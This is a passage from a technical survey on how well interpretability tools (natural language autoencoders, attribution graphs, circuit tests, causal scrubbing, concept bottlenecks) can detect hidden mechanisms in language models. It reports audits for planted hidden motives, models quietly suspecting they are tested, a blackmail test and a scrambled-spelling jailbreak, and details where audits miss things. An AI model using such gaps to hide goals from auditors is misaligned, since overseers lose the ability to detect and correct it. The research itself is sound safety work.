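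NLAs have also helped with problems that nobody planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led researchers to training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In a coding test for destructive behaviour, the descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested 16% of the time, although it never said so. The figure for real conversations was below 1%.

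A clean result is much weaker evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and that the method finds such a motive 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a run that finds nothing, the chance is still

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 46%

If runs were independent, 19 would be enough to bring the chance that all of them miss a real motive below 5%. But runs that use the same NLA also share its limitations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs on a layer just before the middle of Haiku, where earlier research had located a feature for the grader's biases. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but never the grader, so repeating the audit with one of those NLAs might never reveal the motive. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which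 layer to choose.

How much the descriptions reveal also depends on which tokens are read. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions named the word at only 14–27% of positions. Reading every position takes a lot of compute, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. In a test that gave Claude Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, they sampled 50 tokens from each response. Claude openly stated that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected this suspicion, and even the descriptions of tokens next to those statements did not mention it.

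Success with planted motives may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI predictors a transcript and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. NLA descriptions did not improve the predictions for either of the two open models tested. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to find because they put something into the activations that is absent from the prompt. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is often already in the prompt and does not look unusual there.

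They also found that Claude Opus could guess the causes in the four published case studies, including the faulty translations, from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA can still be useful, since far more guesses are plausible than correct. But Šekrst and Geld point out that independent checks confirmed those cases, and that such checks are missing for hidden objectives and strategic deception. They also warn against clearing a model just because its NLA descriptions contain nothing incriminating.

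## Tracing how much of one output passes through the unexplained part

A natural language autoencoder describes one activation at a time, and its descriptions rarely connect a cause with its effect. Attribution graphs trace those connections for a single output. A graph shows which features were active while the model processed a prompt, and its arrows show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the predicted token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) on an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their graphs include a node for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so an auditor can estimate how much of an output came through the unexplained part.

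### Building an attribution graph

An SAE reconstructs the activation at one point in the network, so it doesn't show how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. Ameisen and colleagues used a transcoder, a small network that reads an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output as a sum of a few features. In their preferred version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

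For a chosen prompt, they replace each MLP layer with the transcoder's prediction ŷ and then add back what the prediction missed:

y = ŷ + error

where y is the MLP layer's real output. There is one such error, and so one error node, for each layer and token. They also freeze two things at the values they had in the original run. One is the attention pattern, which determines how much each token position draws from the others. The other is the set of numbers by which the network rescales its activations (normalisation). What remains between one feature and the next is multiplication by constants and addition, so the input to a feature t is

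h(t) = Σ a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of an earlier node s and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the direct routes from s to t. Each term in the sum is one arrow in the graph. The earlier nodes can be features, the starting vectors of the prompt's tokens, or error nodes, which simply count at full strength.

Adding the error guarantees that every activation and output of this reassembled model matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence of understanding. A transcoder that always returned zero would match just as well, because the error nodes would supply the entire output of every MLP layer. The match also holds for only one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the error terms are specific to the input, so an auditor who changes a word in the prompt has to compute new ones.

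Leaving the errors out is a much harder test. Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model on the features alone, with attention working normally, using their largest transcoder for that model, which had 10 million features. The most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens.

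### The replacement and completeness scores

Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, so an auditor who follows a chain of causes back to one can go no further. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how often this happens. To calculate them, they take the absolute value of every arrow and scale the arrows entering each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the arrows along it. If the matrix A holds the scaled arrows, the total strength of the paths between every pair of nodes is

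B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, Aⁿ covers the paths with n steps, and the sum ends because no path can run backwards through the network. A node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output.

Ameisen and colleagues define the replacement score as the fraction of end-to-end paths, weighted by strength, that run from the prompt's tokens to the output through features rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the fraction of incoming arrows that start at features or tokens rather than error nodes, with each receiving node weighted by its influence on the output.

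Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets 70% of its own input from a token in the prompt and 30% from a second error node. Only one path runs all the way from the prompt to the output, and its strength is 0.8 × 0.7, so the replacement score is 56%. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8:

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 76%

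The completeness score gives partial credit for the feature even though some of its input is unexplained.

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for a graph of the 18-layer model completing "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". They compare the cross-layer transcoder with simpler ones that each imitate a single layer:

| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
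| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Even in the better graph, 39% of the influence on the answer starts at error nodes. The two graphs have nearly equal completeness scores, and most of the difference in their replacement scores probably comes from path length. On another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length of 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If each step kept the share of influence given by the completeness score, the replacement scores would be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the measured scores. A long chain of reasoning therefore tends to get a low replacement score even when the features explain most of each step.

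Researchers prune a graph before reading it, because the full version can have millions of arrows, and pruning makes it less complete. In a graph for a made-up acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 (the default setting) and 0.58 with 27, counting the pruned nodes as error. Ameisen and colleagues did not score the even simpler diagrams they use to present their findings, because these deliberately omit necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

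An auditor should also check which definition a study uses. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) counts only features that its software has placed in labelled groups. A post about the same work, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, reports averages of 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement on two questions about capitals in Gemma 2 2B. These averages measure something different from the scores for the 18-layer model, though the numbers are similar. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma 3 4B, a newer model that handles images as well as text. It defines its graphs with nodes for tokens, features and outputs but none for errors, so a reader can't tell from such a graph how much is missing.

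### When contributions cancel

Because both scores use absolute values, they can understate the role of the error when features' contributions partly cancel. Suppose two features contribute +5 and −4 to a node, and an error node contributes +1. The error accounts for 1 of the 10 units of absolute influence, so the node looks 90% explained. But the net input is 5 − 4 + 1 = 2, and the error supplies half of it. If the node is a feature that becomes active only above 1.5, removing the error switches it off.

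Conversely, if a feature contributes +2 and two error nodes contribute +4 and −4, the errors have 80% of the absolute influence but no net effect. Using signed contributions throughout would not solve the problem, because a single contribution can exceed the total. With features at +5 and −5.5 and an error of +1, the net input is 0.5, and the error supplies 200% of it.

Cancellation is milder in one real case. Ameisen and colleagues published a graph of the 18-layer model completing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph lists 41 inputs to a feature that promotes "DAG", and the error nodes among them together contribute about 11% of the absolute influence and about 15% of the net input. This is one feature in one graph, which the researchers chose as a clear example. For any node that matters to a conclusion, an auditor can compute both figures from the graph and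 check whether removing the error would change the result.

### How often the trace succeeds

Anthropic's researchers estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The examples they published come from that quarter, and even in those, the graphs explain only part of what the model did. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features but failed to reconstruct 21.7% of the MLP outputs on average, nearly twice the 11.5% for the much smaller research model.

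Tracing fails more on some prompts than on others. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a request for password-stealing malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals to get past its safety training. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had activated the features for refusal. This didn't surprise them, since the transcoder had been trained on little text of this kind. *What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors* makes the general point that error nodes often carry a substantial share of the influence, especially on complex, rare or unfamiliar prompts. An auditor would most expect a hidden mechanism to act on these same prompts.

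Researchers knew before attribution graphs that feature circuits depend on their error terms. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE features and included the SAE errors as extra nodes. When they removed the errors in the residual stream, the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour much less well, and adding more features did not make up the loss. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP layers did less harm, which is unsurprising because an error in the residual stream affects everything downstream.

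Several groups have since repeated Anthropic's work on open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, software that can trace models with up to 14 billion parameters. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, report that these groups reproduced many of the original findings, usually on simpler behaviours because the models were smaller. In many cases, there were still too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

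They also tried to reduce the errors by training GPT-2 transcoders further, so that the model's predictions would change less when the transcoders replaced all the MLP layers at once. The KL divergence from the original predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the unexplained variance stayed at about 23% and the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. In another experiment, they gave the transcoders an extra linear connection from input to output. Reconstruction improved, but the replacement score generally did not, perhaps because the connection also passed on errors from earlier layers.

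So variance explained, damage to predictions and the replacement score can move in different directions. An auditor who wants to know how much of an output passes through error nodes has to measure that directly.

### What the scores leave out

Both scores take the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for its answer, "B", led back to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step affected the answer by determining the attention patterns. A graph like this could have no error nodes and still omit the decision an auditor cares about.

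Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through interactions between pairs of features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* finds the signals that cause an attention head to attend where it does, without replacing any layer. Both papers address the gap, but a replacement score calculated with frozen attention doesn't show how large the gap was.

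The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive feature can help explain an output. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. When Haiku gives a made-up answer about someone it has little information about, it may be because something wrongly suppressed the features for being unable to answer, which then don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues could find such features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a fictional "Michael Batkin", but this requires a good guess about which two prompts to compare.

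Tracing also misses any mechanism that is inactive on every traced prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare a graph to the record of a single run of a program, because it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Even a perfect trace of all 260 prompts that Ameisen and colleagues used to evaluate their graphs could miss a mechanism that acts on about 1% of similar prompts, by the 3/n rule.

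Wrong labels don't lower the scores. Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabelled some of the features that Haiku uses for addition. They thought one feature was for sums that end in 5, when it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. They discovered the mistake by plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can make a similar plot for a feature that seems to represent harmful requests.

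### Features that take a different route

Even if the transcoder makes no errors, so that both scores are perfect, its features may compute the output differently from the model. This is less likely because the transcoder has to match the output of every layer, not just the final answer. Two sorting programs that had to hold the same contents in memory after every step would probably be the same program. But a transcoder can still imitate a single layer by the wrong method. Researchers at Anthropic built a toy example of this, using a layer that computes absolute values and training data that repeats one input many times.

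A small calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose the repeated input is (2, −1, 2), for which the right output is (2, 1, 2). A faithful transcoder has separate features for the positive and negative values of each number. Three of them are active here, with strengths 2, 1 and 2, which add up to 5. An unfaithful one could have a single feature that recognises this input and writes the whole output at once. The strength of that feature is the length of the output vector:

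√(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3

Both reconstruct the output perfectly, but training penalises the total strength of the active features, so it favours the single feature. An auditor would conclude that the layer has memorised this case. If the auditor changed the first number to −2, the real layer would still return (2, 1, 2), but the memorised feature might not activate.

Cross-layer transcoders can also merge steps that the model performs separately. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small network that solves a logic problem in two steps. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce the network's outputs with features that all read from one layer, and the penalty on active features favors leaving out the intermediate ones. The post covers one artificial task, and work on more cases was under way when it was published. If the problem is common, relying on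 the replacement score could make it worse, because merging two steps shortens the path, and shorter paths tend to score higher.

The 18-layer language model may provide an example. When it completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark", the per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step path through features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this path with features in the first layer. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but it may leave out a real mechanism, because the per-layer graph also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other in turn.

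Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show a collection of lookup tables for particular combinations of digits. Both accounts could be partly right, but transcoder training rewards preserving information and not its geometry, so the graphs might not show a geometric method even if the model uses one.

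Researchers test whether a graph describes the real model by changing a feature inside the model and checking whether the effects match the graph. Hanna and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 2B, which completed "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" with "Austin". The graph showed an intermediate step through features for Texas. They reversed the Texas features and strongly activated the ones for California, and the most likely answer changed to "Sacramento", with a probability of 30%. This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state as an intermediate step.

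Ameisen and colleagues also removed every feature in turn across 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. When they made the same change in the real model and in its replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over the following layers, so predictions about effects many layers later are much less reliable.

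A successful intervention can also be weaker evidence than it looks. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is a fixed sum, so changing the first feature nearly always changes the second as the arrow predicts. The intervention mainly tests whether the effects beyond the second feature match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to exaggerate their changes, for example by setting a feature to the negative of its normal strength when setting it to zero had too little effect. They suspect that their interventions only partly capture the mechanisms, even when the features have the roles shown in the graph.

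## Testing whether a circuit leaves components out

When researchers change a feature in a graph and the output changes as expected, they learn that the feature matters, but not whether the graph is missing other components that matter too. The best-known attempt to test for missing components comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They worked out how GPT-2 small does the names task, in which the model has to give the name that isn't repeated. He and colleagues later used the same task for their certificates.

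The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect which name appears twice, others turn attention away from it, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured F, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many prompts. For the whole model M, F was 3.56. To run a circuit C by itself, they replaced the output of each head outside C with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name should come next but removes the information about which name.

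They set three standards for a circuit, where ∖ means "with these components removed":

faithfulness: F(C) ≈ F(M)

completeness: F(C ∖ K) ≈ F(M ∖ K) for every subset K of C

minimality: for every component v in C, there is some K for which F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) is clearly different from F(C ∖ K)

The circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. A simpler version was more faithful, coming within 0.1 of the model's, even though it was less complete. It omitted several heads, including some that lower the correct name's logit.

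Completeness is the most important standard for finding hidden mechanisms. Suppose a model contains two parallel circuits, C₁ and C₂, and answers correctly if either one works. An auditor who has found only C₁ will get a perfect faithfulness score. But if they remove C₁ from both the explanation and the model, the explanation is empty while the model still answers correctly. This lets the auditor detect C₂ without knowing where it is.

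Testing every subset of even a modest circuit is impractical, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets and each one requires a run over many prompts. Wang and colleagues first removed ten random subsets, then whole groups of similar heads. The circuit and the model responded alike, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The researchers then built up subsets one component at a time, choosing components to make the gap between the circuit and the model as large as possible. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's full logit difference.

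A circuit that was missing something important would therefore have passed a test based on random sampling. A targeted search is a much better test, but it can also miss the worst subset. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running throughout, so even a perfect score would have applied only to the attention heads. When they removed all the MLP layers except the first, the model could no longer do the task.

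Minimality matters less to an auditor, because examining an unnecessary component wastes time but doesn't cause the auditor to miss anything. Removing any component of the names circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of K. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later applied statistical tests to several published circuits and found that removing 20% of the connections from two of them made little difference.

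### Causal scrubbing

An explanation usually identifies which components matter and what information each one carries. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests both claims together. The method turns the explanation into a rule about which activations are interchangeable, swaps as many of them as the rule allows, and measures how well the network still performs.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether the first or second is greater than 3. The explanation says that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two answers, and C is irrelevant. The test starts with an input such as (5, 6, 7) and works backwards from the output:

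1. The explanation says that D holds only a yes or no, so D's activation may come from any other input with the same answer. Suppose the test picks (8, 0, 4).
2. D in turn depends on A and B. A's activation may come from any input whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 1, 9), and B's from any input whose second number is 3 or less, such as (2, 3, 5).
3. Anything that the explanation calls irrelevant, including C and the effect of the second and third numbers on A, comes from inputs chosen at random.

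The network then computes its output from this mixture, and the researchers repeat this many times. If the explanation is right, the answer should still be yes. If the network also uses the third number, or the exact size of the first, the swaps scramble that information and performance falls. An omission can therefore lower the score even if the auditor doesn't know what is missing.

Redwood Research first tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. An explanation that named three heads and what each one checks recovered 93% of the performance. Adding claims about how those heads get their information reduced the score to 72%. In a two-layer language model, the team tested the standard account of induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" when "A" appears again. That account recovered only 35%. The score rose to 86% after the researchers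 expanded the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens and receive information by several more routes. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that the model used many more paths than the simple account includes.

These percentages are hard to interpret. In the bracket test, 0% is the loss when the correct labels are randomly shuffled, which is about 4.4 nats because the model is extremely confident. The 72% result is a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have had a lower loss, 0.573. A few months after publication, one of the researchers admitted being confused about what the scores meant.

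An incomplete explanation can also score too well. Suppose one component adds 4 to the logit difference, another adds 1 and a third subtracts 2, for a total of 3. An explanation that names only the first scores 4, which is higher than the whole model, so the score doesn't show that two components are missing. Leaving out the heads in GPT-2 that lower the logit of the correct name could have this effect. Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary add detail to an explanation wherever that would lower its score most, so the explanation would have to account for such components.

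Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the method's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and recommended judging methods by their usefulness on practical tasks. That may be a sensible research strategy, but an auditor who wants to show that nothing is missing still needs a measure of completeness.

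### Backup components

GPT-2 has something similar to the parallel circuits C₁ and C₂. The logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, though they had expected the circuit to fail. They then found eight other heads that were performing the same function in place of the name movers. They suspected dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so favors networks with backup components.

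In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They removed layers one at a time on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport someone plays. For each layer, they compared its direct contribution to the logit of the likeliest token with how much removing the layer changed that logit. When they removed a layer in the middle of the network, later layers compensated for about 70% of its direct contribution. For instance, if a layer directly added 2 to the logit, removing it would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

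Some of this repair came from later attention layers that contributed more than usual. The rest came from MLP layers that normally suppress the most likely token but did so less strongly. An auditor who ranks components by how much damage removing them does could therefore rank an important layer near the bottom.

If two components are interchangeable, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the auditor has to remove both. Likewise, the auditor has to remove k interchangeable components all at once, and the number of combinations to test grows as quickly as it did when He and colleagues excluded sets of heads. Wang and colleagues avoided most of this search by removing the name movers first and then looking for heads that had become important. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) applies a related correction, but only to circuits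 of 10 to 14 components that are far from fully faithful.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested whether self-repair extends beyond narrow tasks by removing single attention heads from several families of models as they processed ordinary text. Many later heads compensated for the missing one, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later components overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

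Possibly 30% of the repair came from rescaling rather than from backup heads. Before a model calculates its logits, it rescales the final activation to a standard size. Removing a head often makes the activation smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and rescaling multiplies the rest by 1.02 after the head is removed. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. An auditor would be wrong to take the whole difference as evidence of a hidden backup.

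Later layers also partly undo the work of earlier ones even when no component has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next one adds. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the contributions of neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Removing a layer therefore also removes some of the correction it would have triggered, so the removal looks less damaging. The researchers did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so tests developed on that model may underestimate the problem in others.

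### Components that are silent on every test prompt

Completeness can reveal a backup head because removing other heads makes it active. It can't reveal a component that stays inactive throughout the test. If an auditor of the absolute-value network names only the first neuron (the one for positive inputs) and tests only positive numbers, the explanation passes every completeness check:

| Removed from both | Explanation's answer for 3 | Network's answer for 3 |
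|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| First neuron | 0 | 0 |

The test also would not detect a mechanism that activates only on a phrase absent from the test prompts, however many subsets the auditor tried. It would not detect a component that is active but gives the same output on every test prompt either, if the ablation replaces that output with its average.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a related result for evidence gathered only by observing a model. Suppose three prompts produce the activations (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and the output each time equals the first number. The model might ignore the second number, or it might add a hundred times the second number to its output. We can't tell which from these prompts, because the second number never changes. In the paper's experiments, each evaluation group had at most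 eleven prompts, and the changes the researchers made to the activations typically lay almost entirely outside the directions in which the activations varied across those prompts.

An auditor with access to the weights can calculate gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in each direction. Guo and colleagues used gradients to predict whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output, and were right in 91–97% of the cases where removal had an effect. Predictions based on how features varied with the output were right only 17–35% of the time.

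Gradients would reveal the hidden sensitivity to the second number, but not the unused neuron in the absolute-value network. That neuron outputs ReLU(−x), which is zero at x = 3 and stays zero after any tiny change. The auditor would have to make a change large enough to activate it, which requires some idea of which change to try.

### How the score depends on the ablation

A circuit's score can depend as much on how researchers remove components as on the circuit itself. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) used several reasonable methods to rescore the names circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. When they removed individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score was well above 100%. Scores were lower when they replaced outputs with those from another prompt instead of an average, and when they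 removed heads at every token, including the positions where the circuit is supposed to use them.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.3. Averaging the logit differences first and then dividing gives 1.65/2.05, or about 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 300%)/2, or about 188%. The two scores come from the same data but would lead an auditor to very different conclusions.

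These differences would remain even with better measurement, because each ablation partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose program is known exactly. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". The only useful information one connection carries is the position of each token. Setting that connection to zero makes the program fail, so by this test it belongs in the circuit. Replacing it with its value from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt.

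In the names task, zero ablation includes the mechanism that makes the model output a name, while mean ablation holds that behaviour fixed. An auditor looking for hidden mechanisms should be wary of any method that holds part of the model's behaviour fixed. Zero ablation is not a safe default either, because it puts the network in states it never normally reaches, and the resulting damage can be misleading.

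Recent work has found the same sensitivity in newer methods for finding circuits automatically. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four of these methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits of equal size. Sometimes the circuit that scored higher on faithfulness behaved worse on new prompts, even when the same method had already found a better one. The choice of ablation affected how often this happened and how much worse the higher-scoring circuit was. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that the usual normalised score becomes unstable on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, therefore evaluates each circuit in six ways, including tests on paraphrased prompts and related tasks.

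The level of faithfulness an auditor requires can also change which of two models appears to have the simpler mechanism. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* compared an ordinary model with one trained to resist adversarial inputs. On the names task, the ordinary model needed fewer connections to reach 70% faithfulness, and the two tied at 80–85%. At 95%, the ordinary model needed 16,000 connections and the adversarially trained one needed 2,000.

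### Average prompts and worst cases

An average score can hide many failures. For the names circuit, Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts could span 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average partly because very high scores balanced very low ones. It also did better when the repeated name came first in the sentence. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found the same imbalance in circuits that an automated method built from 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on prompts with the other word order scored −0.12 on those prompts but 0.20 on prompts where the repeated name came first.

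*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looks for the worst-case inputs to three published circuits: the names circuit, one for comparing numbers and one for completing documentation in Python code. It measures the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's on each input, then examines the inputs where the divergence is largest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), reviewing this and similar work, reports that circuits generalise poorly to adversarial examples and that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

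An auditor learns more from a prompt where the circuit and the model disagree than from another prompt that raises their average agreement. The disagreement shows that something outside the circuit affected the output, and it gives the auditor a specific case to investigate. A search for such prompts can still miss the worst one, which is one reason some researchers try to prove that a circuit matches the model over a whole region of inputs.

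### When several circuits pass

Even if a circuit passes every test, a different one may pass too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. It also found that several algorithms could match the same network, and that one algorithm could match different parts of it.

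In the names task, the repeated name is always the subject of the last clause, so the explanation that the model rejects repeated names fits as well as the explanation that it rejects the subject. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish them either, because the two properties coincide on every prompt. Wang and colleagues wrote new prompts in which both names were repeated, by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, which suggests that it relies heavily on repetition.

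More varied prompts can settle some disagreements, but matching an algorithm to a network raises a more basic problem. *Causal abstraction*, the formal theory behind many such tests, requires a mapping between the network's activations and the steps of the proposed algorithm. Researchers change an activation, make the corresponding change in the algorithm, and check whether the two outputs agree. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops this theory as a common language for the field. Researchers usually restrict the mapping to linear functions, but the theory does not require this.

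Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, and under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm. Intuitively, if every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough mapping can work as a lookup table, assigning each activation whatever value the algorithm needs at that step, even if the network never calculates that value. A perfect match would then be evidence about the mapping's flexibility, not about the network.

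Allowing only linear mappings makes the test meaningful again, but it assumes that the network stores information linearly, so the test would miss a mechanism that stores it some other way. Sutter and colleagues argue that once researchers allow nonlinear mappings, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity is acceptable. An auditor should at least ask how complex the mapping was and whether it also worked on inputs the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

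*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that distinguish living things from objects in four models, and repeated each search with three different sets of prompts. The circuits overlapped by 80–100% and did far better than random ones. This is good evidence that the search is reliable, but repeated runs of one method may all miss the same component.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also questions whether an explanation needs to be unique. For predicting or steering a model, it may not matter which of several adequate circuits a researcher uses. It matters more to an auditor trying to show that nothing is hidden, because one circuit may include a component that another omits. If two adequate circuits share few components, the auditor has good reason to suspect that each is incomplete, and can remove both at once to see whether the model still works.

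## Building models whose unexplained part is a separate channel

An auditor who removes circuits from an ordinary network doesn't know where the unexplained part is, because the network wasn't designed to be explained. Some researchers instead train models that make their predictions through human-readable parts and send everything else through one separate channel. The auditor can then switch off that channel to see how much the model depends on the unexplained part.

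### Concept bottlenecks and side channels

The standard design of this kind is the concept bottleneck. One network takes a picture and estimates how likely it is to show whiskers, a tail and so on. A second network, often a single linear layer, predicts from these estimates alone whether the picture shows a cat. People or other models label the concepts in the training data, so each concept has a meaning before training begins.

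A concept bottleneck model can't distinguish between inputs that have the same concept values. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used eight concepts to classify photographs of clothing into ten classes. The concept "Tops" applies equally to T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so a predictor given the correct concepts for every photograph was right only 60% of the time. A network without a bottleneck reached 92.7%.

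The usual fix is a side channel, which carries extra numbers from the picture to the final prediction without passing through the concepts. Adding one raised the accuracy of Kalampalikis and colleagues' model from 57.1% to 92.4%. These extra numbers have no assigned meaning, and training for accuracy doesn't favor the concepts over the side channel. In the extreme case, the side channel computes the whole answer and the concepts have no effect.

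### How often the side channel changes the answer

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) proposes running the model twice on each input, once normally and once with the side channel's numbers replaced by values that don't depend on the input, such as their average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the two predictions agree.

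A score from n random test cases comes with a guarantee called Hoeffding's inequality:

P(|measured SIS − true SIS| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives

δ = √(ln 40 / 2n)

With 1,000 cases, δ is about 0.043, so a measured score of 60% means the true score is between 55.7% and 64.3% with at least 95% confidence. Debot and Marra give 58–62% for this example, but under the inequality, a range that narrow requires about 4,600 cases.

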